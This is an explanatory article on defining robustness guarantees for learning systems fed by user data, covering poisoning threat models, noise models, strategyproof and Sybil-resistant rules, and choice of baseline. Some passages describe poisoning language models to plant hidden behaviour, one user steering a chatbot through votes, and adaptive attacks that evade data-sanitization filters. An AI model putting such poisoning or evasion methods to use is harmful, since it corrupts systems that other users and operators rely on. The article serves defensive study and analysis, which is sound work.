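# Defining robustness for machine learning systems that learn from users' data, and why guarantees are hard to state

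## Why ordinary learning guarantees fail when users supply the data

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when something is wrong with its data. Much of the subject concerns systems that learn from their own users. Shopping sites rank merchants by their reviews, mail services learn from the messages people report as spam, social networks order posts by what people click on, and chatbot makers retrain their models on users' upvotes and downvotes. Some of those users want a particular result and supply whatever data will bring it about. This is called data poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. It need not involve a break-in, because an attacker can inject false data simply by opening a user account (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang,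 *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2017).

Researchers have tried to prove that particular systems withstand a stated amount of poisoning, or that poisoned data cannot make a system treat one group of people much worse than another. Such a proof needs an exact definition of "robust" or "fair", but people mean several things by each word, and an exact definition tends to capture only one of them.

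### How a system learns from ratings, clicks and reports

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, give the standard form of the learning problem for recommenders. Each record contains a user u, an item i, and the feedback r that the user gave the item. The system chooses the function f that predicts r from u and i with the smallest total error over all records. It can then recommend the items with the highest predicted feedback. Clicks and reports fit the same form, with r equal to 1 if the person clicked or reported and 0 if not.

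When someone opens the main timeline on X, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and ranks them with models that predict how this user will engage with each one, according to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Each post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 likes. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight is down to 5.0. The trade outlet PPC Land lists 15 kinds of action that the model in X's 2026 release predicts, including blocks and reports. Anyone who replies to a post or reports it is therefore also labelling a training example, and X has disclosed roughly how much that kind of action counts toward a post's score.

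People exploit this weakness in practice. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) describes how spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in the app stores. Language models that learn from votes have the same weakness. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could change what a model tells everybody.

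### What the ordinary guarantee covers, and the step that breaks

Learning theory starts from a population, written p*, of all the cases the system will meet, each with its correct answer. The quantity of interest is the test loss L(θ), the average error that a rule θ makes on new cases from p*. Nobody can observe this loss directly, but the error on the training examples is a good estimate of it under the theory's central assumption, which is that those examples are independent random draws from p*.

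Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, bounds the error in this estimate. For one fixed rule and n independent examples, the probability that the rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples and t = 0.02, this bound is about 0.0007. A learner picks its rule after looking at the data, so the estimate has to hold for all the candidate rules at once. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is a thousand times larger, but widening t to 0.03 reduces it to about 0.00003. If the learner then picks the candidate with the lowest training error, that candidate's true error rate is almost certainly within six percentage points of the best candidate's.

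If an attacker adds records, those records are not draws from p*, because the attacker chose them, perhaps after seeing everyone else's. The inequality still holds for the honest records, but the learner cannot tell which those are, and no such bound holds for the combined data. Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but it does not help against an attacker who keeps supplying the same share of the records, say 3%, as the dataset grows. Poisoned records can also all bias the model in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes tend to cancel to some extent.

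It is worth being exact about how the damage happens. Steinhardt and colleagues use the fact that errors are never negative, so the total error on all the records is at least the error on the honest ones. A rule that fitted everything well would therefore fit the honest users well too. The attacker's job is to supply records that no available rule can fit together with the honest ones. The learner then gives up some accuracy on honest people to reduce its error on the fakes. (A very flexible model may fit both by memorising them, in which case the step from training examples to new cases fails instead.)

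### Five honest raters

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose five honest people rate an item 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. Someone who wants to promote the item opens m fake accounts, called Sybils, and rates it 10 from each. The site publishes either the mean of all the ratings or their median, the middle rating in sorted order.

| Fake accounts (m) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 0 |
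| 5 | 50/10 = 5 | 5, by the usual convention |
| 6 | 60/11 ≈ 5.45 | 10 |

When m = 5, the two middle ratings are 0 and 10, so any number between them is a median, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint.

The mean is a learner of the kind described above, since it is the number that minimizes total squared error. With one fake account, publishing 0 would give a total squared error of 100, all of it from the fake rating. Publishing 1.67 lowers the total to about 83, which is an improvement by the system's own measure, even though the error on the honest ratings rises from 0 to about 14.

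The median, which minimises total absolute error, doesn't move with up to four fake accounts. With six, it moves all the way to the attacker's score, which leaves it further from the honest score than the mean. The median is therefore more robust than the mean only if there are few enough fakes, and the site can't tell from the ratings alone how many there are. Six 10s and five 0s could come from five honest people and six fakes, or from six honest enthusiasts and five fakes hired by a competitor.

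### When users also report the objective

In the example, the site had a sensible goal but bad evidence. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Christiano's doctoral thesis (2017), describes a case in which the goal itself goes wrong. A marketplace uses a learning algorithm to recommend merchants who will get good reviews. One merchant pays for good reviews, and the algorithm may then recommend that merchant.

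In an invented example, honest buyers rate merchant A at 4 on average and merchant B at −5. B has ten honest ratings and buys thirty ratings of 10, which raises its average to (−50 + 300)/40 = 6.25. The algorithm then switches its recommendation from A to B. The average rating of the recommended merchant rises from 4 to 6.25, but the average rating from honest buyers who follow the recommendation falls from 4 to −5. The algorithm optimised the ratings it received correctly, and a better optimiser would have switched to B sooner.

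Engineers normally catch a bad model by testing it on examples they held back from training. If they hold back a random quarter of B's reviews, about three in four of those will also be fake, so the test will favour B. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of examples that any new version has to get right before launch. That suits a spam filter, because staff can read a message and decide whether it is spam. A marketplace would have to buy from the merchants and rate them in-house, which is feasible for a few of them.

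Christiano writes that learning guarantees often "cease to be meaningful" in this situation. A guarantee may still be true, but it bounds the total loss that users report, and a manipulator can report any loss. Low losses from paid reviewers can more than offset high losses from real customers. Christiano's own bounds count only the losses of honest users, although the system cannot identify who those users are.

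### The four parts of a guarantee

If the rating site claims that its scores are robust to fake accounts, it has to state four things before anyone can check the claim: its threat model, the quantity it protects, the baseline for that quantity, and the order of "for every" and "there exists" in the guarantee.

The threat model is the stated limit on what dishonest users can do and know. It includes a budget, the amount of dishonest input that the guarantee allows for. The site might allow for four fake accounts, each of which adds one rating anywhere on the scale. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add records but not alter existing ones, because that would require breaking into the system. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest data. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates,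 and security engineers have long considered it bad practice to depend on secrecy.

The choice of what to guarantee matters just as much. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. They also built a focused attack that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. A bound on the filter's overall error rate would rule out the first attack but not the focused one, because one missing email in 100,000 hardly changes the error rate.

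Measuring harm requires comparing the actual output with a baseline outcome. For the five raters, the natural baseline is 0, the score they would have produced alone. If all five misjudged the item, a guarantee with that baseline preserves their mistake.

The order of the quantifiers is the easiest part of a guarantee to get wrong. "For every attack there exists a rule that defeats it" is nearly useless. Against six fake ratings of 10, the rule "delete every 10, then take the mean" gives exactly 0. But an attacker who reads the rule can submit 9s instead, and the mean is then 54/11, or about 4.9. A useful guarantee has the form "there exists a rule such that, for every attack within the budget, the harm is at most some stated amount", so the site must choose its rule before the attacker chooses the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues write this as a game in which the attacker picks the poisoned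 records with full knowledge of the defender's method. They want to bound the largest test loss that any choice of records can cause.

The median is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest honest ratings as long as there are fewer fake ratings than honest ones, whatever the ratings are. If all five honest raters give 0, fewer than five fake ratings cannot move the median from 0. The guarantee protects much less when honest raters disagree. Suppose their ratings are −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, with a median of 0. Two fake ratings of 10 move the median to 10, which the guarantee allows because some honest raters gave 10.

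Zhang and colleagues define a recommender as robust if, for every change to the training data up to a given size, its outputs on the test cases stay within a given distance of those it would have produced after training on clean data. The size limit is the budget, and the clean-data model is the baseline. A site that shows everyone the same fixed list regardless of the data meets this definition, so a robustness guarantee has to come with some evidence that the system is useful.

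### Proved defences and tested ones

Most machine learning defences in use have no proof of security. People adopt them because they appear to work, and new attack techniques may defeat them. NIST contrasts them with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove security under stated conditions.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that a defense can stop existing attacks and still fail against attacks designed to evade it. They took five filters that delete suspicious training records, such as those far from their class average or their nearest neighbours. The existing attacks they tried did not get past these filters, so they designed new ones. A record with several near-copies beside it is never far from its neighbours, so they placed the poison in tight clusters. For filters that still caught these clusters,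 they added the filter's test to the attack as a constraint and searched for the most damaging records that would pass it. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%. The earlier tests were valid evidence, but only about attacks that somebody had already thought of, and Koh and colleagues warn that such tests can give "a false sense of security".

The same cycle of defence and attack recurs in neighbouring fields. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites a study in which seven of nine published defences against doctored inputs broke under attacks tailored to them, and a later one in which thirteen more did. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) finds that many poisoning defences are still tested only against weak attackers, such as those who choose their poisoned data at random. Commercial services limit how much each account may do, and according to Bursztein this is a major reason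 for the busy black market in accounts. Christiano sees no reason to expect designers to beat attackers in the long run, and notes that Google executives have defended keeping the ranking algorithms secret because manipulators might exploit them.

A proof can end the cycle of new attacks and defences because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it does so only "for a given threat model", as Steinhardt (2017) notes in *Provably Secure Machine Learning*, a set of workshop slides. His work with Koh and Liang shows how much a guarantee depends on that model. They studied a filter that deletes records far from the true centre of their class, on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Even with 30% poisoned data, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and they derived an upper bound of 7% for every possible attack. The bound is approximate because it assumes that training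 error tracks test error and that the filter deletes little of importance from the honest data. It also assumes that the filter has the true centres, which no real system does. When they computed the centres from data that included the poison, the attacker could shift the centres, and the error reached 40%.

One system can contain both proven and unproven protections. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence against hostile text that a language model reads while it works. A proof covers who may authorise an action, and all 12 attempts to get round it failed. A separate text defence, which has no proof, stopped 94% of a fixed set of injected instructions but did somewhat worse against attackers who adapted to it.

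Proofs about poisoning are harder to obtain. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) notes that certifying a model by training many copies of it takes a lot of computation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) adds that certified defences based on randomising the training data have mostly used simple schemes, such as training on random subsets or flipping labels at random, because more elaborate schemes are difficult to analyse.

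## Stating what dishonest users can do

The threat model "up to 1% of the data may be dishonest" does not define most of what an attacker can do. On a site with a million ratings, 1% is 10,000 ratings, which could come from 10,000 accounts with one rating each or from one very active account. It also does not specify whether the attacker can remove honest ratings as well as add false ones, or how much of the honest data the attacker has read before starting.

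### Records, accounts and shares

The simplest way to limit an attacker is to cap the number of records they can affect. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes six attackers who can insert, delete or modify at most ρ records, or combine these actions. A cap on records suits data that can't be reliably traced to an owner, such as web pages that a company collects to train a language model. About 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of quite different sizes.

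An attacker's budget grows with the dataset if it is stated as a share of the records, but not if it is stated as a count. One hundred records are 1% of 10,000 but only 0.001% of ten million. Stating the budget as a share therefore means assuming that the attacker will do a thousand times more work when the site is a thousand times bigger. That may be roughly true of everyday spam reports, where a fairly steady part of a large stream is dishonest. But a share of the whole dataset doesn't specify where the bad records are. With a million ratings, a 1% budget allows 10,000 false ones, which could all go to one product that has 200 honest ratings.

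If the attacker is limited by the number of accounts they control, the learner can use the fact that it knows which account supplied each record. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, imagine a phone keyboard that learns which word people meant by a given typo, while saboteurs run some of the phones. If the learner pools all the records, an attacker who supplies a share η of them can force an error of about η in the estimated frequencies, however much data there is. If the attacker instead controls a share η of the users, and every user supplies m records, the best achievable error is of order η/√m. Qiao and Valiant's algorithms were slow, but Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, give an efficient algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of that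 error.

To see why more ratings per user help, suppose a site wants to know whether 50% or 51% of ratings are positive. With one rating per user, an attacker who controls 1% of users can make either case look like the other. With 100 ratings per user, an honest user gives an average of 50 positive ratings in one case and 51 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 5. The distributions of these totals differ by about 8%, so the attacker must control about 8% of users to hide the difference.

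The guarantee weakens as honest users differ from each other. If their individual distributions can differ from the average by up to ω, the guaranteed error grows by an amount of order ω. That increase may be small for typos, but honest tastes on a film site differ so much that it would be larger than the damage the guarantee was supposed to limit. An account budget also needs a cap on activity, because otherwise one account can supply most of the data. Some certificates therefore limit both the number of accounts and the number of records per account.

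### Adding, deleting, replacing and relabelling

In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) describe the attacker's permitted actions with a cost function ρ(x, y), which assigns a number to changing record x into record y. These numbers may average at most 1 per record across the dataset. If ρ is 100 for every change, for example, an attacker facing 10,000 records can change 100 of them, or 1%. An infinite value forbids a change, so for an attacker who can alter only labels, ρ is infinite for any change to the rest of the record.

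The most obvious way to attack an open review site is to add ratings, but an attacker can also replace honest ratings by taking over existing accounts, or may get honest reviews taken down by filing false complaints. Suppose 52 people rate a product 0 and 48 rate it 10, so that the median is 0. An attacker who can only add ratings needs four extra 10s to produce a tie, while one who can replace ratings needs to change only two, because each replacement removes a 0 and adds a 10. A site that has proved its score safe against three added ratings may therefore still be vulnerable to three hijacked accounts.

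Label-only attacks suit systems where users judge content that someone else supplied. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) gives two examples: a person who gives low scores to products in a public catalogue, and a person who opens a mailbox to report spam as legitimate mail. The assumption that the attacker controls only labels can easily fail in the mailbox example, because the same person could also send the messages and so control their text. NIST describes the opposite restriction, "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the content but someone else labels it. That fits a company whose own staff label the content that users upload.

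Some guarantees allow the attacker to change every record, but only slightly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats such bounded changes separately from arbitrary replacement. Limiting the size of each change makes sense for slightly altered images or measurements but fits reviews poorly, because a paid reviewer who hated the product can still give it five stars.

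### Contamination, malicious noise and nasty noise

Three standard models combine these choices. In each of them, D is the population of honest records and η is the rate of corruption.

In Huber's contamination model, which dates from 1964, the attacker chooses a distribution E of bad records, and the learner receives independent draws from the mixture

D′ = (1 − η)D + ηE.

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, records arrive one at a time. Each starts as an honest example drawn from D. Independently for each record, with probability η, the attacker replaces the honest example with anything at all before the learner sees it, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones.

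In the nasty noise model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined in 2002, the attacker reads a complete honest sample of n examples, chooses which ones to corrupt, and replaces them with anything. The number of corrupted examples must follow the binomial distribution of heads in n flips of Valiant's coin.

| Model | Who picks the corrupted records | What the attacker knows of the sample |
|---|---|---|
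| Huber contamination | Chance | Nothing |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The examples so far |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | All of it |

Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 messages, including 20 legitimate ones from a small supplier, and η is 1%. Under malicious noise, the attacker controls about ten messages chosen at random, and probably none of them comes from the supplier. He can replace all ten with copies of the supplier's messages labelled "spam", but the genuine examples still outnumber the copies by about two to one. Under nasty noise, he can choose about ten of the supplier's messages and relabel them as spam, which leaves the filter with about ten labelled "spam" and ten labelled "legitimate".

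According to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), Huber contamination, malicious noise, and an attacker who reads the whole sample and then adds records are equivalent, in the sense that a learner that withstands one can be turned into one that withstands another if it has polynomially more data. Nasty noise differs because the attacker also removes honest examples of his choice.

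Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that whether nasty noise makes learning harder depends on what the learner is allowed to assume. If an efficient learner works under malicious noise for every population, there is also an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same noise rate η. The error rises from ε to at most 1.01(ε(1 − η) + η), so with η = 1%, an error of 2% rises to at most about 3%. This holds because removing some honest examples has the same effect as drawing the data from a slightly different honest population, and the original learner already works for all populations.

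This argument fails if the learner works only for one known population, and the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, say 100, Blanc and colleagues construct a task that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate. Under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. The labels encode a secret key using an error-correcting code. An attacker who can only add examples has to contradict the true ones, so the learner can tell which parts of the key are in doubt, whereas an attacker who replaces examples can flip parts of the key without being detected.

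The construction is artificial, and the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The gap is a factor of two for a more ordinary class of algorithms, those whose output stays the same if someone adds one example twice, once with each label. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate η, one can build an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The spam filter above shows the same ratio, since ten replacements produce the tie that would take twenty additions.

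Malicious noise is a reasonable model for a site where strangers can add data but cannot change or remove anyone else's. If attackers hijack accounts or remove honest records, a proof for malicious noise may still hold, but someone has to check whether it relied on a known population.

### What the attacker knows

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Black-box tests fairly measure what an outsider can do today, but a lasting guarantee cannot depend on secrecy. "White-box" covers several kinds of knowledge, some of which matter more than others.

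A larger sample can compensate for letting an attacker see the honest data. Blanc and Valiant compare an attacker who reads the sample before corrupting it with one who must commit to the corruption beforehand. For each set of permitted actions, any algorithm that withstands the uninformed attacker can be made to withstand the informed one by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. In their theorem, the new sample size grows with the fourth power of the original, so an algorithm that needed 1,000 records might need more than a trillion. That is a worst-case bound, and the gap can be smaller. For Huber's additive attacker, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) found that in one standard problem, testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution, the informed attacker raises the number of records needed from n to about n^(4/3).

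Defending against an attacker who has read the data sometimes requires a larger sample. Suppose a site estimates its number of users by sampling visits and counting pairs that come from the same person. A sample of 10,000 visits from a population of a million would contain about 50 matching pairs on average. An attacker who has read the sample can remove nearly all of them by deleting 50 visits, or 0.5% of the data, which makes the population look far larger than it is. An attacker who must act before the sample is drawn does not know which visits will match. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for estimates of this kind, the informed attacker raises the required sample from roughly the square root of the population size to roughly the population size. Reviews and ratings are usually public, so it is safer to assume that the attacker has read them.

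Blanc and Valiant's defence works only if the system draws its subsample after the attacker has finished, so the random bits are worth protecting. If 1,000 of 100,000 reviews are false, a random subsample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. An attacker who can predict the draw and choose which reviews to replace can corrupt the entire subsample with the same 1,000 false reviews. The draw could be predictable if the software reuses a seed (the starting number for its random number generator) or chooses accounts by a fixed formula applied to their names. NIST also lists attackers who tamper with the random number generator itself.

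It also matters whether the attacker knows which case the system will decide. In targeted poisoning, the attacker can concentrate the whole budget on that one case, and the unavoidable error can be much higher. A bound on average error therefore does not protect a job applicant or a small merchant whom somebody has singled out, as the focused attack on SpamBayes showed.

Most live systems keep learning, so the attacker can watch each new version and adjust. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* allows for an attacker who changes objectives during training, depending on the state of the model. If a site retrains every day, the guarantee must also specify whether the attacker's budget renews. A budget of 100 fake accounts might mean 100 in total, or 100 new ones each day as staff delete the old ones, which is 36,500 a year.

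### Malicious and strategic users

All the attackers so far could do anything within their budget, whether or not it benefited them. Many dishonest users have narrower aims. A strategic user has a preferred outcome and misreports only when this brings the result closer to it. A learning method is strategyproof if no user can ever do better by misreporting. In Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formal condition is that for every user i, every possible set of reports D₋ᵢ from the others, and every false report D̃ᵢ,

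Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ*, D₋ᵢ)) ≥ Jᵢ(π(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ)).

Here Dᵢ* is the user's truthful report, π is the policy that the system learns, and Jᵢ is that policy's value to user i, averaged over the randomness in the reports.

Suppose five people think an item deserves scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and each wants the published score to be as close as possible to their own. If the published score is the mean, honest reports give 5.4. The person who believes 2 can lower it to 3 by reporting −10, so lying helps them. If the published score is the median, honest reports give 5, and this person can't bring it closer to 2. Any report of 5 or below leaves the median at 5, and any higher report raises it.

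The argument assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite score and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) recounts Moulin's 1980 result for such preferences. Among rules that treat all voters alike and never choose a score when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse, the strategyproof ones are exactly the generalised medians. A generalised median for n voters combines n − 1 scores fixed in advance with the n reported favourites and takes the median of them all. With five voters, fixing two scores at −10 and two at 10 gives the ordinary median, while fixing all four at −10 gives the lowest reported favourite.

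The lowest rating is therefore a strategyproof score, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) confirms that the same holds for the second lowest, the third lowest and so on. But strategyproofness does not protect against malicious users, since a single user who doesn't care about accuracy can bring the lowest rating down to −10. If the site instead drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, one malicious user cannot push the score outside the range of the honest ratings, but the score is not strategyproof. With the five raters above, it is about 5.3, and the person who believes 4 can lower it to about 4.7 by reporting −10.

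The two kinds of guarantee also make different assumptions about users. *Strategyproof Learning* (2021) points out that research on malicious participants usually assumes that the vast majority are honest. A strategyproof rule needs no budget, because it allows for everybody being strategic. This makes it useful when most people exaggerate a little, since any budget below one half would then fail. It suits a known panel of people who care about the result, but not paid reviewers who care about the payment.

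Requiring strategyproofness can make the outcome much worse when the choice is not a position on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a language model or other system learns to produce what they prefer. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof and one strategic participant can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a participant who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and the method gives it weight.

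A strategyproof method does little better in the worst case. With k participants, it may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must in effect either obey one fixed participant or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for the group. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) notes that strategyproofness reduces accuracy even in simple prediction problems.

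Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming more about which policies are available. They estimate each participant's preferences separately, take a median, and choose a policy cautiously given the uncertainty. The result is approximately strategyproof. Their definition covers a participant who lies by answering throughout as if he had different preferences, but not one who answers honestly except for flipping a few selected comparisons.

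### When accounts are cheap

Strategyproofness also assumes that each person reports once. In the example above, the person who believes 2 cannot bring the median below 5 by lying. But if he opens two more accounts and truthfully reports 2 from each, the ratings are 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the median drops to 4.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider voting rules that remove this temptation. They require that nobody gain by casting the same vote again from another account, and that nobody be worse off for having voted. Together, these conditions force a rule to ignore how many times each vote is cast. Suppose a new voter has the same preferences as an existing voter and casts the same vote. By the first condition, the existing voter does not prefer the new result. By the second, the new voter does not prefer the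 old one. If there are no ties in anyone's preferences, the result must be unchanged, so a thousand identical votes count the same as one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that when voters can have any preferences, no such rule can treat all the options alike.

When the options lie on a line, the "target rule" resists fake identities, and *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) extends this result to tree-shaped sets of options. Under this rule, a rating site fixes a target score in advance and publishes it if it lies between the lowest and highest reports. Otherwise, the site publishes the report nearest to the target. With a target of 0, a thousand ratings of 9 and a single rating of 2 produce a score of 2, so few people would want a rating site that used this rule.

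Most systems therefore still count accounts, and their guarantees assume that only a limited share are fake. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, explained in 2002 why this assumption is weak. If each dishonest participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of fake identities tolerates only a share φ/g of dishonest participants. For example, if dishonest users run 50 accounts each, a site that can withstand 20% fake accounts can withstand only about 0.4% dishonest users.

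Douceur also examined ways to check that accounts belong to different participants without a trusted authority. A system can require each account to complete a task that uses up computing power or storage, but a participant with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest one can still run 100 accounts. If the checks do not all happen at the same time, the number is unlimited, because the attacker can reuse the same equipment for one account after another. Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones fails once enough of the existing ones are fake. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which have no owner. A website can act as the authority itself, or rely on phone companies, banks or governments to identify people. This makes accounts harder to get, but it also shuts out some honest users.

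Assuming a fixed share of fake accounts is especially misleading when a site has few users or a product has few reviewers. An attacker who wants a share α of all accounts needs αh/(1 − α) fakes if there are h honest accounts. Exceeding 10% takes 1,112 fakes on a site with 10,000 honest users, but only three among 20 honest reviewers of one product. The attacker also need not stop at 10%. Once fakes make up half the accounts, no one can tell from the data alone which half is honest. Qiao and Valiant note that the learner can get around this by offering several answers or obtaining a small amount of verified data.

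A budget in accounts or money is easier to justify than a share of users. If an attacker can spend B and an account costs c, the guarantee should cover B/c accounts, however many honest users there are. The budget then depends on the current price of an account, which someone can look up, and on what the attacker stands to gain. A share of 1% suits a hospital that knows every person who enters its data, but for a site with free sign-up it is a guess about how many accounts an attacker will open.

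## Choosing what the system's output is compared with

A site must choose a baseline to compare its output with before it can measure the harm from fake accounts, even if it knows how many an attacker can open. Suppose five customers review a phone charger on a scale from −10 to 10 and give it 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, an average of 7. They don't know that it overheats, and a safety laboratory would score it −5. The median score from all 1,000 buyers, if the site asked them, would be 4. A competitor then posts five fake ratings of −10, lowering the published average to −1.5. The site now recommends another charger, which the five customers would rate 0.

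| Baseline | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the fake data | 7, the average of the honest ratings | 8.5 points |
| Objective truth | −5, the laboratory's score | 3.5 points |
| Best result for the honest users | Buying this charger, which they rate 7 on average | 7 points per purchase |
| Preference of a legitimate electorate | 4, the median of all 1,000 buyers | 5.5 points |

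The attack moved the published score closer to the laboratory's score. Without it, the two would have differed by 12 points. A claim that the site's scores are "robust to five fake accounts" could refer to any of these four comparisons.

### The output without the fake data

Write Y for the honest records, Z for the fake ones, and A(…) for the system's output after training on the records in brackets. With the first baseline,

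harm = d(A(Y), A(Y, Z)),

where d is some measure of distance. Certificates, which prove that one particular output cannot change, rest on the same comparison.

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, applied this baseline to collaborative filtering, the practice of recommending to a person what similar people liked. They imagine a new user who rates products one after another. Before each rating, the system predicts it twice, once from the honest data and once from all the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distortion over the first n products is the root-mean-square difference between the two predictions:

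dₙ = √( (1/n) · Σₖ E[(x̂ₖ(Y) − x̂ₖ(Y, Z))²] ).

Their main theorem covers algorithms that they call linear. A linear algorithm learns a probability model of people's ratings, and the model it learns from all the data is a weighted average of the model it would learn from the honest data and the one it would learn from the fakes. If a share r of the profiles is fake, the weights are 1 − r and r, and

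dₙ ≤ √( (1/(2n)) · ln(1/(1 − r)) ),

whatever the fakes contain. This holds because the combined model gives every sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest model gives it. On a logarithmic scale, its predictions for the whole sequence are therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)) worse. That total does not grow with n, so the average per product shrinks as the user rates more products.

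If 10% of profiles are fake, the bound falls to about 0.05 after 21 ratings. A system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without manipulation would then be right about 75% of the time. If half the profiles are fake, reaching the same bound takes 139 ratings.

Nearest-neighbour methods, which were common in commercial recommenders at the time, have no such protection. They find the past users whose ratings best match the new user's and average what those neighbours thought of the next product. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, all honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones. Each has rated some pairs of products and left the others blank. The manipulators copy every honest profile and fill in the blanks with false ratings. When the system predicts the new user's opinion of the next odd-numbered product, the best matches fall into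 three groups of equal size:

- honest users who rated the product 1
- the fake copies of those users, which also contain a 1
- fake copies of honest users who had left the product blank, which contain a false 0

The prediction is therefore 2/3 when it should be 1. The same thing happens at every later pair, because each honest neighbour has a fake copy that matches the new user equally well. The distortion stays at about 0.24 however many products the user rates. For a linear algorithm facing the same share of fakes, the bound is below 0.24 after seven ratings and about 0.06 after 100.

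Yan and Van Roy also ran tests on real film ratings from Netflix. They trained on 4,000 users, tested on 1,000 others, and added fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles. The fake profiles gave top marks to half of the 500 films and imitated ordinary ratings on the rest. A nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the theoretical bound, while a linear method and one that becomes linear as its data grows stayed below it. For users with long rating histories, the nearest-neighbour method was also the least accurate of the three on clean data, so robustness did not require giving up accuracy here.

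The guarantee is an average over products and, as Yan and Van Roy acknowledge, does not protect any particular one. For example, moving one prediction out of 100 from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of only 0.1. The guarantee also assumes a user who rates products just as the clean model would predict, so it does not cover people whose ratings that model would have predicted wrongly.

This baseline suits a system that already works well on honest data. It misleads when the honest data is wrong, as with the charger.

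### Stable and useless

A recommender that predicts the same number for everything has zero distortion under every attack, just as the fixed list meets Zhang and colleagues' definition. Yan and Van Roy therefore report accuracy alongside distortion.

A milder version of the problem occurs in working algorithms. In another of their examples, half of the honest profiles rate everything 1 and the other half are blank. The manipulators add the same number of profiles, half rating everything 0 and half blank. The nearest-neighbour prediction drops from 1 to 1/2. Their linear method makes less extreme predictions when some profiles are blank, so its prediction drops from about 3/4 to 1/2. Both systems make the same prediction under attack. The linear one has half the distortion only because its prediction was further from the right answer before the attack.

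One way to add a usefulness condition is to require that A(Y) is within ε of the right answer and that A(Y, Z) is within δ of A(Y). The output under attack is then within ε + δ of the right answer. The constant recommender has δ = 0 but a large ε. In the example with 80% accuracy, the 80% is the usefulness condition and the loss of five percentage points is the distortion.

### An objective truth

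With the second baseline, the harm is the distance between the output and the correct answer, d(A(Y, Z), θ*). The constant recommender fails this test without any extra condition. This baseline suits spam filtering, exam marking and image labelling, where someone can find the correct answer with enough effort.

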